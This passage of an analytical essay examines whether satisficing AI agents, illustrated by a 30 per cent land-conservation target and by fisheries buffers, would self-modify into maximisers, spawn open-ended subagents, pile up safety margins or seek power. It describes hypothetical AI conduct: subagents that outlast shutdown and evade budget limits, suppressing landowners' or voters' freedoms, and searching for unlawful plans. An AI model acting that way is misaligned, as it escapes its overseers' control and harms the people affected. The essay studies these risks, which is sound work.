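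However, it can do this without becoming a maximiser. It could sign a contract before the toss that commits it to the 32 plan, or raise its own threshold to 32 for the later decision. Both changes give an expected value of 30, and neither creates an agent that seeks ever more land. The example shows that a satisficer sometimes has to constrain its later decisions. Creating a maximiser is a convenient way to do that if the agent can't tell in advance which offers it will need to refuse.

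Armstrong added the example to the post and later went further than Yudkowsky, writing in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers aren't reflectively consistent. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different cases. A satisficer can approve another satisficer as its successor when the successor would also meet the target, but in BruceyB's case an ordinary satisficer wouldn't meet it.

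The agent needs to rewrite its code because it judges each decision separately as it comes. An agent that commits to a whole policy in advance would compare two policies before the toss. "Accept the 30 plan if the toss goes well" has an expected value of 29, and "hold out for the 32 plan" has an expected value of 30. Only holding out is acceptable, so the agent adopts that policy and follows it when the offer comes. It doesn't reconsider the threshold halfway through, so it never has to edit its code.

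Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent, which the post calls "timeless", would already behave like a maximiser, at least in many situations. One reader disagreed, because the resemblance disappears when several policies meet the target. If a bad toss gave 30 per cent instead of 28, the two policies would be worth 30 and 31. A maximiser would still have to hold out for the extra land, while the satisficer could accept either policy and break the tie in its usual way. Armstrong added that an agent with limited computing power, which can't be sure of working out every policy beforehand, might become a maximiser as a precaution. This is plausible for a 23-target plan with years of unpredictable negotiations, though a general instruction to revisit the plan before accepting offers might work just as well.

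Maximisers, like satisficers, can face a conflict between planning ahead and deciding step by step. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that judges each action only by what the action causes. The agent is about to be copied and to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its copy. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. By its own standard, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change. The agent is a maximiser throughout, so a modest target isn't the only thing that can lead an agent to want to rewrite its decision rule.

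### Whether the threshold belongs inside the utility function

One of Armstrong's critics argued that the result follows from a poor choice of utility function. The satisficer's utility rises with every paperclip, as a maximiser's does, and the threshold is an external limit on how hard the agent tries. An agent that can remove that limit will eventually ignore it. The critic compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes.

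The remedy is to put the threshold inside the utility function, as the capped objective min(x, 30) does. An agent with this objective can lose by rewriting itself as a land maximiser. In the earlier choice between a certain 24 per cent and an even chance of 15 or 40, the maximiser would take the gamble, so the capped agent would count the rewrite as a loss of 1.5 points. If both options were certain to reach 30, as Plans A and B are, it would be indifferent to the rewrite.

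*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) finds that an agent of this kind will not rewrite its utility function if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that instead optimises the utility it receives at each moment has an incentive to change the function, and one that doesn't know self-modification is possible may change it by accident. The paper adds that keeping a utility function stable does little good if the function was bad to begin with.

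Armstrong replied to the critic that a capped agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. A satisficer by Armstrong's definition tends to become a maximiser, while a satisficer by the critic's definition already is one. Armstrong said that they agreed on these facts and were arguing about language, and the critic accepted this.

They were right about the word "satisficer", but "maximiser" is too broad for the question of land. A maximiser of min(x, 30) would be satisfied with Plan A, while a maximiser of x would insist on Plan B. A government therefore can't tell from the word "maximiser" whether the system will seek more farmland after it reaches 30 per cent. It is more useful to ask whether an agent would accept becoming a maximiser of land, which depends on the agent's rule.

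| Present rule | Would it accept becoming a land maximiser? |
|---|---|
| Expected-value floor, one decision at a time | Yes, if the maximiser expects at least 30; it sometimes has to |
| Expected-value floor, whole policy in advance | Yes, if the maximiser expects at least 30, but it needn't if it can work out the policy |
| Probability floor of 0.9 | Only if the maximiser would have at least a 0.9 chance of reaching 30 |
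| Capped objective | Only if it would lose nothing under the cap |
| Least cost | Only if no other route to 30 is cheaper |
| Band from 30 to 35 | Only if the maximiser would end within the band |

A band offers the clearest protection against an agent rewriting itself as a maximiser. An agent with a band would refuse to become a land maximiser, because a land maximiser would choose Plan B and end at 45 per cent, outside the band. Armstrong's original argument applies in full only to the expected-value floor, which also leads an agent to accept the reckless gambles described earlier. Replacing that floor with almost any of the other rules would weaken the case for self-rewriting.

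### Effort and opposition

Some readers objected that maximising takes a lot of resources. One proposed another definition of a satisficer, as an agent whose utility is p − c, where p is the number of paperclips and c is a penalty for the resources it uses to calculate and gather information. It stops when another paperclip would add more to c than to p. A second reader answered that this agent is also a maximiser, with the penalty included in its utility function.

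*We Are Optimizers* contrasts two ways of selling a house without holding out for the best price. An instrumental satisficer accepts a good offer because the time saved is worth more elsewhere. A genuine satisficer would accept it even if the time saved had no other use. The agent with utility p − c is an instrumental satisficer, and it stays modest only while effort lowers its utility enough. If computing becomes cheap, it will search for longer and make more paperclips. Armstrong's agent is a genuine satisficer. Its threshold stays the same however much effort is required, but it has no aversion to effort either.

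The other practical objection is that people resist ambitious systems. A reader suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because the attempt could fail, and might instead make modest demands that people are more likely to grant. Landowners might cooperate with a system that would stop at 30 per cent but refuse to deal with one that would never stop. If their refusal left a maximiser with an expected 28 per cent, becoming one would no longer be acceptable to a satisficer with a 30 per cent target.

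But a competent maximiser would anticipate the resistance. If greedy plans lead to lawsuits and modest ones succeed, it will choose a modest plan for as long as that works best. Armstrong's inequality therefore still holds when people oppose greedy behaviour. It fails only if they penalise the system for being a maximiser, which requires them to detect the change, perhaps by inspecting its code or auditing its records. A government could impose this penalty by inspecting systems regularly and withdrawing land-buying powers from any that had changed their objectives. Without inspection, a system might keep the landowners' trust after the change.

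### Handing the work to another agent

A system can create a maximiser without altering itself, by building one, hiring one or starting an organisation that behaves like one. A commenter on the 2011 post thought this was the more serious problem, because a "minion" that gathers resources may carry on unsupervised after the original agent is satisfied. Another observed that an agent without access to its own code could still build a maximiser, or a self-copying machine that is far from being a maximiser but still extremely dangerous. Arbital likewise warns that a satisficer might create mechanisms that don't satisfice, either inside itself or in its environment.

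A participant in a 2026 discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, argued that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal after it has achieved the parent goal. This is a good reason to expect an agent acting alone to stop buying land at 30 per cent. But the argument fails if the agent delegates the subgoal to a programme it creates, because buying more land may be that programme's whole purpose rather than a means to reach 30 per cent.

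A system with a modest target could create a maximiser that is not an advanced AI, such as a self-expanding restoration programme. A region might have conserved 18.45 per cent of its land at the end of 2026 and have until the end of 2030 to reach 30 per cent. The system sets up a trust that restores land, sells carbon credits from the new forest and spends the proceeds on more land. If the conserved area grows by 13 per cent a year, it reaches 18.45 × 1.13⁴ ≈ 30.1 per cent at the deadline. If nothing stops the trust and the area keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 38.4 per cent two years later and 62.6 per cent by the end of 2036.

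This plan satisfies the expected-value floor and the probability floor, and it earns the maximum score under the capped objective. It also satisfies a band from 30 to 35 per cent, because the formula measures x only at the end of 2030. An upper limit that would prevent the system from becoming a land maximiser can therefore fail to stop it from creating one. The band would rule out the trust only if it also applied in later years.

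Tim Tyler's essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, about machines that can be switched off, describes a dilemma with such time limits. If an agent has preferences about the world after its switch-off date, it has a motive to leave subcontractors behind to manage that world. If it has none, it can leave its problems for the period it doesn't care about, just as it might leave waste behind. The land trust would be such a problem, because a system indifferent to everything after 2030 needn't want the trust to expand but has no reason to stop it.

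### When delegation would be the cheapest route

Whether a system would choose such a programme depends largely on cost. Suppose the region could buy or protect land directly for $2 million per percentage point, so that closing the 11.55-point gap would cost $23.1 million. The trust costs $9 million to set up and then finances its own growth. Adding a dependable way to stop it at 30 per cent, with independent monitoring and legal controls, costs another $1 million.

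A system that follows the least-cost rule would choose the trust without the stopping mechanism, because it achieves the same result by 2030 for $9 million instead of $10 million. It would do so even though it gains nothing from the trust's later expansion. If the system had to pay $0.5 million a year to run the trust after 2030, and its cost term covered the next five years, the open-ended version would cost $11.5 million. The version that stops would still cost $10 million if it had no running costs after the deadline, so the same rule would favour stopping. The choice here depends more on which costs the cost term counts, and for how long, than on the 30 per cent target.

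The delegate also has to be good enough at the job. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the value of delegating to an AI system as dependent on the system's alignment, accuracy and reach. Older economic models of delegation often assume that the person delegating knows the agent's bias, which the paper describes as unrealistic for AI. A system that hires another system faces the same uncertainty. It needs a delegate that can forecast results well, has enough power to secure land, and won't divert the money to another purpose.

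A land maximiser comes close to meeting the last condition for a system with a capped objective while the total is below 30. Both prefer more land to less when the results are certain. They may disagree about gambles that could pass the cap, but a contract could forbid those. They disagree mainly about what to do after reaching 30, and extra land beyond that point is no worse under the capped system's objective. The delegate could therefore suit the system very well even if it is bad for the people who set the target.

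A short deadline discourages the most ambitious forms of delegation. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, notes that short horizons and goals that take few resources to meet make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile than direct work. A system with a few months left might negotiate with landowners itself, because a new trust could spend those months hiring staff. Investment makes more sense when the gap is large and the system has several years to close it. By this reasoning, the 2030 deadline gives some protection, but less if the system can set up an effective programme in a week.

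Restrictions on the original system may not help if it can act through another. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong notes that creating a powerful subagent would serve many of the goals an AI could have and tends to get around limits on the AI's own resources or location. A ceiling on the conservation system's budget would leave the trust free to raise and spend its own money. Switching off the original might also come too late. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that turning off an AI does little good once its subagents are carrying out the task, because people then have to control or shut down the subagents.

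Tyler suggests that an agent should treat any minions it makes as part of itself, so that switching it off includes switching them off. It should also keep track of subcontractors and tell them to stop. Before shutting down, it would enter a quiet state in which its utility depends on taking none of the actions it previously took to gain utility. In the region example, the system would have to wind up the trust's purchasing operation before it could count its work as complete.

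Tyler thought that such steps would be "pretty effective". Armstrong is less hopeful, because if the definition of a subagent is imperfect, the system might create something just outside it. A copy of the system's own software would clearly count, and most people would include the trust. A harder case is a law, drafted by the system and passed by a parliament, that indefinitely pays landowners for every additional hectare they conserve. The law has no goals or intelligence, but the payments could keep increasing the conserved area for decades after the system had switched itself off.

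## Building a margin against uncertainty

In the example of the region with four plans, Plan A was certain to conserve exactly 30 per cent of the land. Real plans are never that certain. Landowners pull out of agreements, courts overturn designations, and a new survey may show that a reserve is smaller than the map suggested. A system that aims for exactly 30 per cent will therefore often fall short, so it can have a reason to aim higher even if its objective gives no credit for land beyond 30 per cent.

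### How far above 30 to aim

Suppose the final share of land, x, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean is the share the system aims for. Its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results scatter around the mean, is 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of results fall within 2 points of the aim. A system that aims for 30 percent has an even chance of falling short.

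Under the capped objective, E[min(x, 30)], aiming slightly higher improves the score only in those cases where x would have ended below 30. If m is the aim, then

d/dm E[min(x, 30)] = P(x < 30)

In words, the value of the next point of land equals the chance of a shortfall.

| Aim (per cent) | Average capped score | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.20 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 29.83 | 0.16 |
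| 34 | 29.98 | 0.023 |
| 36 | 29.999 | 0.0013 |

Raising the aim from 30 to 32 adds 0.63 to the score, while raising it from 34 to 36 adds less than 0.02. The gain never reaches zero, because the cap removes the reward for land that is certainly surplus but not for land that might be needed, so an agent that paid nothing for land would keep adding it.

A probability floor gives a definite stopping point. The agent must aim at 30 + zσ, where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the required probability.

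| Required probability of reaching 30 | z | Aim if σ = 2 | Aim if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 36.2 | 33.1 |

An agent that requires only a 0.95 probability of reaching 30 can stop planning for more land once it aims for 33.3. An agent following the best-chance rule, "maximise the probability of reaching 30", has no such stopping point. It prefers an aim of 36.2 to 34.7, and 39.5 to 36.2, because each higher aim lowers the risk of failure, which is about one in a million at 39.5. Only the size of the region limits how high it aims.

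If extra land had a cost, the system would stop widening its margin sooner. Suppose each extra percentage point of land costs $2 million. The best aim is about 36.1% if success is worth $1 billion to the region, and 39.6% if it is worth $1 trillion. Making success a thousand times more valuable adds only 3.5 points because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution.

Real errors may have fatter tails. If they follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the aim for 0.95 is 32.7, slightly lower than before, but the aim for 0.999 rises from 36.2 to 41.8. Telling the two distributions apart at that level would take records from thousands of comparable cases, which no conservation agency has. Demanding extreme confidence therefore makes the margin depend on a guess about events that hardly anyone has observed.

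When the target is a band, the agent may be unable to reach a 0.95 chance of success by adjusting its aim alone. With a band from 30 to 35 and σ = 2, the best aim is the middle, 32.5, and the chance of landing inside is only 0.79. To reach 0.95, the agent would have to reduce σ to less than 1.3. The upper limit that rules out overshoot therefore also increases the pressure to make the result predictable.

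### Bostrom's argument about checking

Extra land is one protection against failure. Another is to keep checking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an obvious way to restrain an AI system that makes paperclips, which is to ask for exactly one million and then have it stop. He argues that it might not stop:

1. A reasonable agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed. It might have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips might be false.
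2. If there is any chance of failure, counting again has some chance of helping.
3. The expected utility of continuing is therefore higher than that of halting, and the agent goes on counting and building equipment to count with.

Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an agent turns more and more of the world into equipment for a goal that looked modest. He allows for exceptions if the agent has a special kind of motivation system or if its goal penalizes strategies that affect the world too widely.

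An agent told to make at least a million paperclips could make a thousand spares, which would take less work than endless recounts. An agent that needs exactly a million can't use spares, so it has to find and correct its errors. Target 3 sets a minimum, so protecting extra land can replace much of the checking.

On the cost of checking, one reader of *Superintelligence 12* pointed out that information has a price and that a well-designed mind would weigh it. Another thought that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a maximiser that never stopped optimising. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose success is again worth $1 billion, the agent sees a one in 1,000 chance that it has failed, and each recount finds 90 per cent of errors in time to correct them. The first recount is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $1 billion = $900,000. If it finds nothing, the chance of failure falls to about one in 10,000,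 so a second recount is worth about $90,000 and a third about $9,000. If each recount costs $50,000, the agent should recount twice and then stop.

This calculation assumes that the recounts fail independently, but ten counts with the same faulty sensor may be no better than one. It also works only if recounting has a real cost to the agent. Bostrom's agent cares only about the paperclips, so $50,000 matters to it only if it could otherwise use the money to make or check them, or if its designers included spending in the objective.

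Another reader proposed limiting the AI's computing time, space and energy, and letting it stop at 89 to 95 per cent certainty. The same reader acknowledged that Bostrom had discussed similar limits at length and still thought such an AI would be extremely hard to constrain. A further reply warned about what an agent might do before making its ten paperclips. If the goal sets no penalty for slow or lavish preparation, the agent might first take over the planet and build a heavily defended factory, then make the paperclips and shut down for good. Telling it to do nothing afterwards would not prevent this.

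A deadline limits both problems. If the count takes place at the end of 2030, the agent can't spend centuries preparing, and checking after that date is useless because the agent can no longer correct the result. But if the goal requires the result to last, checking stays useful for as long as that requirement applies.

If an agent has a required confidence level, it no longer has to continue just because some doubt remains. With a level of 0.95, it can stop once it is 95 per cent sure that it has met its target. It does not also have to be 95 per cent sure of that estimate, because the single probability already includes its doubts about the count, the sensors and its own memory.

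That probability can fall again if the system discovers a new source of error. Suppose it has aimed at 33.3 with σ = 2 and then finds that its satellite images often confuse plantations with natural forest. If this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, and the system must aim at 35.9 to keep the probability at 0.95. A more capable system may think of more ways it could be wrong, which could lead it to set a larger margin.

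### Why ecological results are hard to be sure of

An AI system working on conservation has many reasons to be uncertain. Monitoring is patchy, and most protected areas count towards the official total with no reported assessment of how well they are managed.

Extinctions can also lag far behind their causes. A long-lived tree or tortoise may survive for decades in a fragment of habitat too small for it to breed successfully. Ecologists call the losses still to come an "extinction debt". A region could record no extinctions in 2030 and appear to meet Target 4 while many of its species were already on course to disappear. Counting the survivors more often would not reveal this unless the counts also covered breeding and the number of young.

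Wild populations rise and fall even when people leave them alone. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic. According to its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), natural changes in the size of a fish stock from one year to the next can be larger than the effect of fishing. An agent that must keep a population above a minimum could therefore fail even if it made no mistakes.

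Disputed definitions create a different kind of uncertainty, because no measurement can settle them. The two figures for conserved land, 18.45 and 26.8 per cent, differ by more than four times the σ of 2 used above.

A system might try to satisfy every definition by adding a larger buffer. At sea, only about 35 per cent of the designated area is effectively protected. If that ratio held, the system would need to designate about 86 per cent of the ocean to protect 30 per cent effectively. It would be more sensible to improve the existing reserves or to ask the governments which definition they meant.

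### Buffers, better data and control

A system that isn't sure enough of reaching 30 per cent can aim higher, measure better, or suppress whatever makes the result vary. All three raise the probability of success, but they affect other people very differently.

A larger buffer requires more land. With σ = 2 and a floor of 0.95, the buffer is 3.3 points, which would cost $6.6 million at $2 million a point.

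Better measurement can reduce the buffer needed. If new surveys and earlier warnings of failing reserves reduced σ from 2 to 1, the aim would fall from 33.3 to 31.6, saving about $3.3 million in land. A system following the least-cost rule would spend up to that amount on the surveys. People would usually welcome this response, although monitoring can be intrusive when it tracks what farmers do on their own land.

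Suppression reduces variation by acting on its causes. Few people would mind a system fencing a reserve against stray cattle. But the share of conserved land also varies because landowners can leave a scheme, voters can elect a government that wants to cancel it, and courts can find it unlawful. Restricting any of these freedoms would lower σ as effectively as a fence. To suppress natural variation, a system with a minimum population target for one species might feed that species every winter and shoot its predators, or put out every fire in a forest whose trees need fire to release their seeds.

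The probability floor doesn't distinguish between these responses. Suppose a survey costs $3 million and a contract clause that stops landowners from leaving costs $1 million in legal fees. If both reduce σ by the same amount, a system following the least-cost rule will choose the clause. The landowners' lost freedom is another harm that the cost term leaves out.

### How fisheries scientists set the margin

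Fisheries managers have worked with explicit margins since the late 1990s. ICES starts from a limit, B_lim, the weight of breeding fish below which there is a high risk that too few young will join the stock. Scientists can only estimate a stock's size, so ICES sets a higher precautionary level, B_pa, as well. The difference between the two levels is the buffer. The formula is

B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

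Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated breeding stock in the latest year. Comparing a stock with B_pa shows whether scientists are at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above B_lim, as Magnusson explains in the documentation for software that calculates B_pa.

This calculation is the same as the one for land, except that it uses logarithms because errors in estimating fish stocks tend to be proportional. An estimate might be 20 per cent out whether the stock is large or small. If the logarithm of the true stock follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of the estimate, 95 per cent confidence requires log(estimate) − 1.645σ to be at least log(B_lim). Taking exponentials gives the formula.

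With σ = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(0.329) = 1.39, close to the 1.4 that ICES often uses by default. According to ICES (2022), the report of a workshop on these levels, scientists use the default when their estimate of σ is missing, very uncertain or unrealistically low. One passage of the report omits "exp", which would put the precautionary level at about a third of the limit, but another gives the formula correctly.

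The published figures for northern hake also fit the formula. ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) gives a limit of 61,563 tonnes of breeding females and a σ of 0.147. With these values, the formula gives 78,404 tonnes, one tonne less than the published level. The default σ of 0.2 would have given about 85,500 tonnes, so the better data reduce the buffer by about 7,100 tonnes.

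Keeping a buffer means catching fewer fish. The same document forecasts that catching 124,324 tonnes of hake in 2026 would leave the stock at its limit, while catching 96,575 tonnes would leave it at the precautionary level. The buffer therefore reduces the catch by 27,749 tonnes, or 22 per cent. For blue whiting, the scenarios in ICES's *Blue whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) in subareas 1-9, 12, and 14* (2025) put the reduction at about 890,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent. ICES advised far lower catches, of 54,912 tonnes of hake and 851,344 tonnes of blue whiting, because its advice also aims for high catches over the long term.

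*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) tested more than 80 rules for setting catches in simulations of three over-exploited stocks. Buffers and thresholds for stock size both reduced the risk of overfishing, but they also lowered the expected catch. The catch lost for a given reduction in risk depended on the species, the rule and the level of uncertainty, so a bigger buffer is not necessarily better.

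For most long-lived stocks with good data, the ICES rule sets a standard fishing rate while the stock is above a trigger and reduces the rate in proportion to the stock's size when it falls below. For hake, the trigger is the precautionary level, B_pa, of 78,405 tonnes, and the standard rate is 0.24. If the stock fell to 70,000 tonnes, the advised rate would be 0.24 × 70,000 / 78,405 ≈ 0.21. If a stock could not recover to its limit within the forecast year even without fishing, ICES advises a catch of zero.

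ICES follows natural variation in fish stocks rather than trying to suppress it. In its advice document, it explains that managers can directly control only fishing, and that varying the catch with the stock yields more over the long run than taking the largest constant catch the stock could sustain. A capable AI system might have many more ways to hold a population steady, so the same lack of power might not restrain it.

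### What the 95 per cent leaves out

The σ in the formula measures uncertainty about the current size of the stock. It doesn't cover uncertainty about where the limit should be, which can be much larger. For herring west of Scotland, the methods compared in the 2022 workshop report give limits from 46,600 to 430,770 tonnes, a ninefold range against which a multiplier of 1.4 gives little protection.

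For 32 of 79 stocks in an ICES review, scientists had set the limit at the stock's smallest recorded size. Such a limit may reflect past fishing more than biology, and if a stock is already depleted, it could encourage further depletion. ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* recommended in 2024 that scientists stop using the smallest recorded size as the limit for this group.

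One response to uncertainty is to leave a larger margin. Cardinale and co-authors argued in 2025 that the fishing rate expected to give the highest long-term catch should be an upper limit rather than a target, because the usual calculations leave out some uncertainties. The 2024 workshop also found that fishing below that rate has benefits, and that the main drawback is a smaller catch in the short term.

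Even a sound buffer can fail. ICES (2025) reported that a growing number of fish stocks in the Celtic Seas were below their limits, although fishing pressure had fallen over the previous decade. Too few young fish had been joining many of them.

### When a buffer becomes a runaway one

Fisheries buffers stay finite partly because the people who estimate the uncertainty don't decide how much risk is acceptable. MAFMC (2015), a document from the council that manages fisheries off the US mid-Atlantic coast, quotes federal guidance that treats measuring scientific uncertainty as a technical matter for scientists and the acceptable risk of overfishing as a policy choice for the council. New Zealand expresses its choices as probabilities. According to a review of national systems in ICES (2022), a strategy there should have at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching its target stock, at most a 10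 per cent chance of breaching a "soft" limit that requires a rebuilding plan, and at most a 2 per cent chance of breaching a "hard" limit that may close the fishery.

An AI system that chose its own confidence level could justify almost any margin by moving from 0.95 to 0.999 and beyond. Fixing the level at 0.95 prevents this but leaves the system free to revise σ, which has the same effect. People would also need to check σ, preferably against evidence the system didn't produce. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes one such check, in which researchers compared different assessments of the same fish stocks and measured how much the results varied. That variation gives a basis for a minimum buffer. For land, independent teams could map the same region, and the system would have to explain any σ much larger than the spread of their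 results.

Fisheries have another safeguard that a land target lacks, because a cautious fleet catches less when it is uncertain about a fish stock. Under Target 3, a cautious system conserves more land when it is uncertain, so an overestimate of σ would extend its activity instead of halting it. The buffer would grow further if the system had to meet other targets at the same time or keep the land conserved for decades.

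No margin is large enough for some fish stocks. They vary so much that they have more than a 5 per cent chance of falling below their limit even if nobody fishes, according to the 2022 workshop report. Under a strict reading, the rule then sets the permitted fishing rate at zero. Such cases will probably become more common as models include more sources of uncertainty, according to the report, which also describes a proposal to measure only the risk that fishing adds to the risk the stock would face anyway.

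A land system could be in the same position, with no lawful plan that gave a 95 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent. When a fish stock can't meet the standard, ICES scientists advise a catch of zero. A land system with a probability floor might instead keep looking for an unlawful plan that met it, unless its designers had told it to report the best probability it could lawfully achieve and wait.

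## Acquiring land, money and influence to reach the target

A system that must be 95 per cent sure of conserving 30 per cent of a region has to aim for about 33.3 per cent, and each extra percentage point takes land and money that other people now control. Many AI safety researchers expect capable systems to seek such resources whatever their goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for it. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should tend to pursue them. A system whose target is 30 per cent and no more might be an exception.

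### What an extra option is worth

The argument rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let S be the set of plans an agent can choose from, let S′ contain all of those plans and some others, and let V be the value of a plan to the agent. Then

max V over S′ ≥ max V over S

An agent that gains options without giving anything up can still choose the plan it would have chosen without them, so the best value it can achieve cannot fall.

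The gain from access to another plan may still be zero. Suppose the region's only plan is D, which has a capped value of 29.5. Adding Plan A, which is certain to achieve 30 per cent, raises the best value to 30. Adding Plan B, which is certain to achieve 45 per cent, then raises it no further because the cap is 30. An agent with the capped objective would spend some resources to gain access to A but, once it had A, would spend none on B.

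The inequality also doesn't guarantee that an agent will achieve the best value available. If Plan A is the only option, an agent following the expected-value floor is certain to reach 30 per cent. If Plan C is added, with an even chance of reaching 20 or 60 per cent, the agent accepts either plan. Choosing between them at random would cut its chance of reaching 30 per cent to 75 per cent, so a satisficer can do worse with more options.

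Having more options also tends to have drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that it takes more deliberation and may cause resentment among those with fewer. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Something can therefore be useful to have without being rational to pursue. If an AI system's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

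Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the case for convergence in very general terms. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways and asks how often an agent with random goals would choose the more powerful of two positions.

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Chance of choosing it |
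|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything the weaker one offers, and more | Above one half |
| Interiority | A range that is wider in every direction | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least one half |
| Permuted interiority | As interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Above one half |

"Random" means that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The agents maximise expected utility. Survival usually counts as power by these definitions, because an agent that still exists can do nothing and get the same result as if it had been switched off. Money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, since they may help with whatever an agent is trying to do, though Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". If a position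 is stronger in every direction, the agent will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

This result does not apply to a threshold target once success is certain. A plan with no chance of failure is already at the edge of what is possible, so no other position can extend beyond it in every direction. But suppose a system is only 95 per cent sure of reaching 30 per cent, and more money would make it 99 per cent sure. Under the best-chance rule, the money is worth 0.04, on a scale where certain success is worth 1. Under a probability floor of 0.95, the money is worth nothing, because the system already meets the floor.

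### Three outcomes and six goals

Tarsney's results are about maximisers, but an earlier theorem by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covers a much wider range of agents, including satisficers. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing the goal can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another.

Suppose group B contains more outcomes than group A. The decision rule is retargetable n ways from A to B if swapping utilities between outcomes can turn every goal that leads the agent to A into n different goals that lead it to B. No two of the original goals may produce the same new goal. The theorem follows by counting. Among all the versions of any goal that such swaps can produce, at least n times as many lead to B as to A.

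Turner and Tadepalli's example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. Group A contains only the ghost, and group B contains the two fruits, which Pac-Man can reach only by staying alive. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Their satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

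| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Acceptable outcomes | Chance of a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost, cherry | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost, apple | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Ghost, cherry | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Ghost, apple | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry, apple | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry, apple | 1 |

The average chance of a fruit is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 2/3. Two of the six assignments make a fruit more likely than the ghost, four make them equally likely, and none makes the ghost more likely. (The paper's caption has two-thirds of the assignments strictly favouring the fruits under every rule it tabulates. For the satisficer the share is one-third, but the theorem still holds.)

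Running through every assignment treats the three outcomes alike, so each is chosen a third of the time on average. Two of the three are fruits, which gives the average of 2/3. A maximiser gets the same average as a satisficer, and so does an agent that minimises utility. Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 leaves only the outcome worth 10 acceptable but doesn't change the average. A modest threshold therefore gives no protection by this measure.

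"Tend to" in the paper's title refers to this average across rearranged goals. It doesn't mean that any one agent is likely to seek power. An agent with the utilities in the table's top row has an even chance of choosing the ghost, whatever the other five rows contain.

The theorem matters most if designers cannot control which goal a system ends up with. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable, because they can produce agents for more kinds of task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change of reward can make it collect treasure elsewhere, whereas an algorithm that explores well can be trained to go almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. If so, designers who were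 in effect picking a goal at random would probably get a power-seeking agent.

### One known target

People don't choose the 30 per cent target at random, so we can learn little about a system with this target from the average over other goals. Suppose such a system has brought a region safely above 30 per cent. It can close its land fund, keep the fund idle, or keep it and go on buying land. All three options meet the target. A satisficer that breaks ties at random will keep the fund two-thirds of the time, but only because the choice is random. A system following the least-cost rule would close the fund if running it cost anything.

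Even the two-thirds figure depends on how someone lists the futures. If four agencies could each receive the leftover money, closing the fund becomes four futures instead of one, and the chance of keeping it falls from two in three to two in six. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this weakness. The paper replaces the single "shut down" state in such a model with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. An earlier theorem by Turner and others then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. If a defender replies that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

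Thorstad adds that rearranging an agent's values on paper doesn't change its behaviour. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts would make a crime the best choice. That doesn't mean a decent person was lucky not to become a criminal, because neither upbringing nor AI training shuffles values at random.

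This objection is strong if the system has learned the target it was given, but weaker if training has taught it something else. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. A conservation system trained only on regions far below 30 per cent could make a similar mistake. Every extra point of land would have earned a reward, so its training would not have distinguished "reach 30 per cent" from "get more land". Thorstad considers such errors much less likely in capable language models, which can readily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. A conservation agency could test for the error by checking whether the system still buys land in practice regions that start at 35 per cent.

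### How much power would be useful

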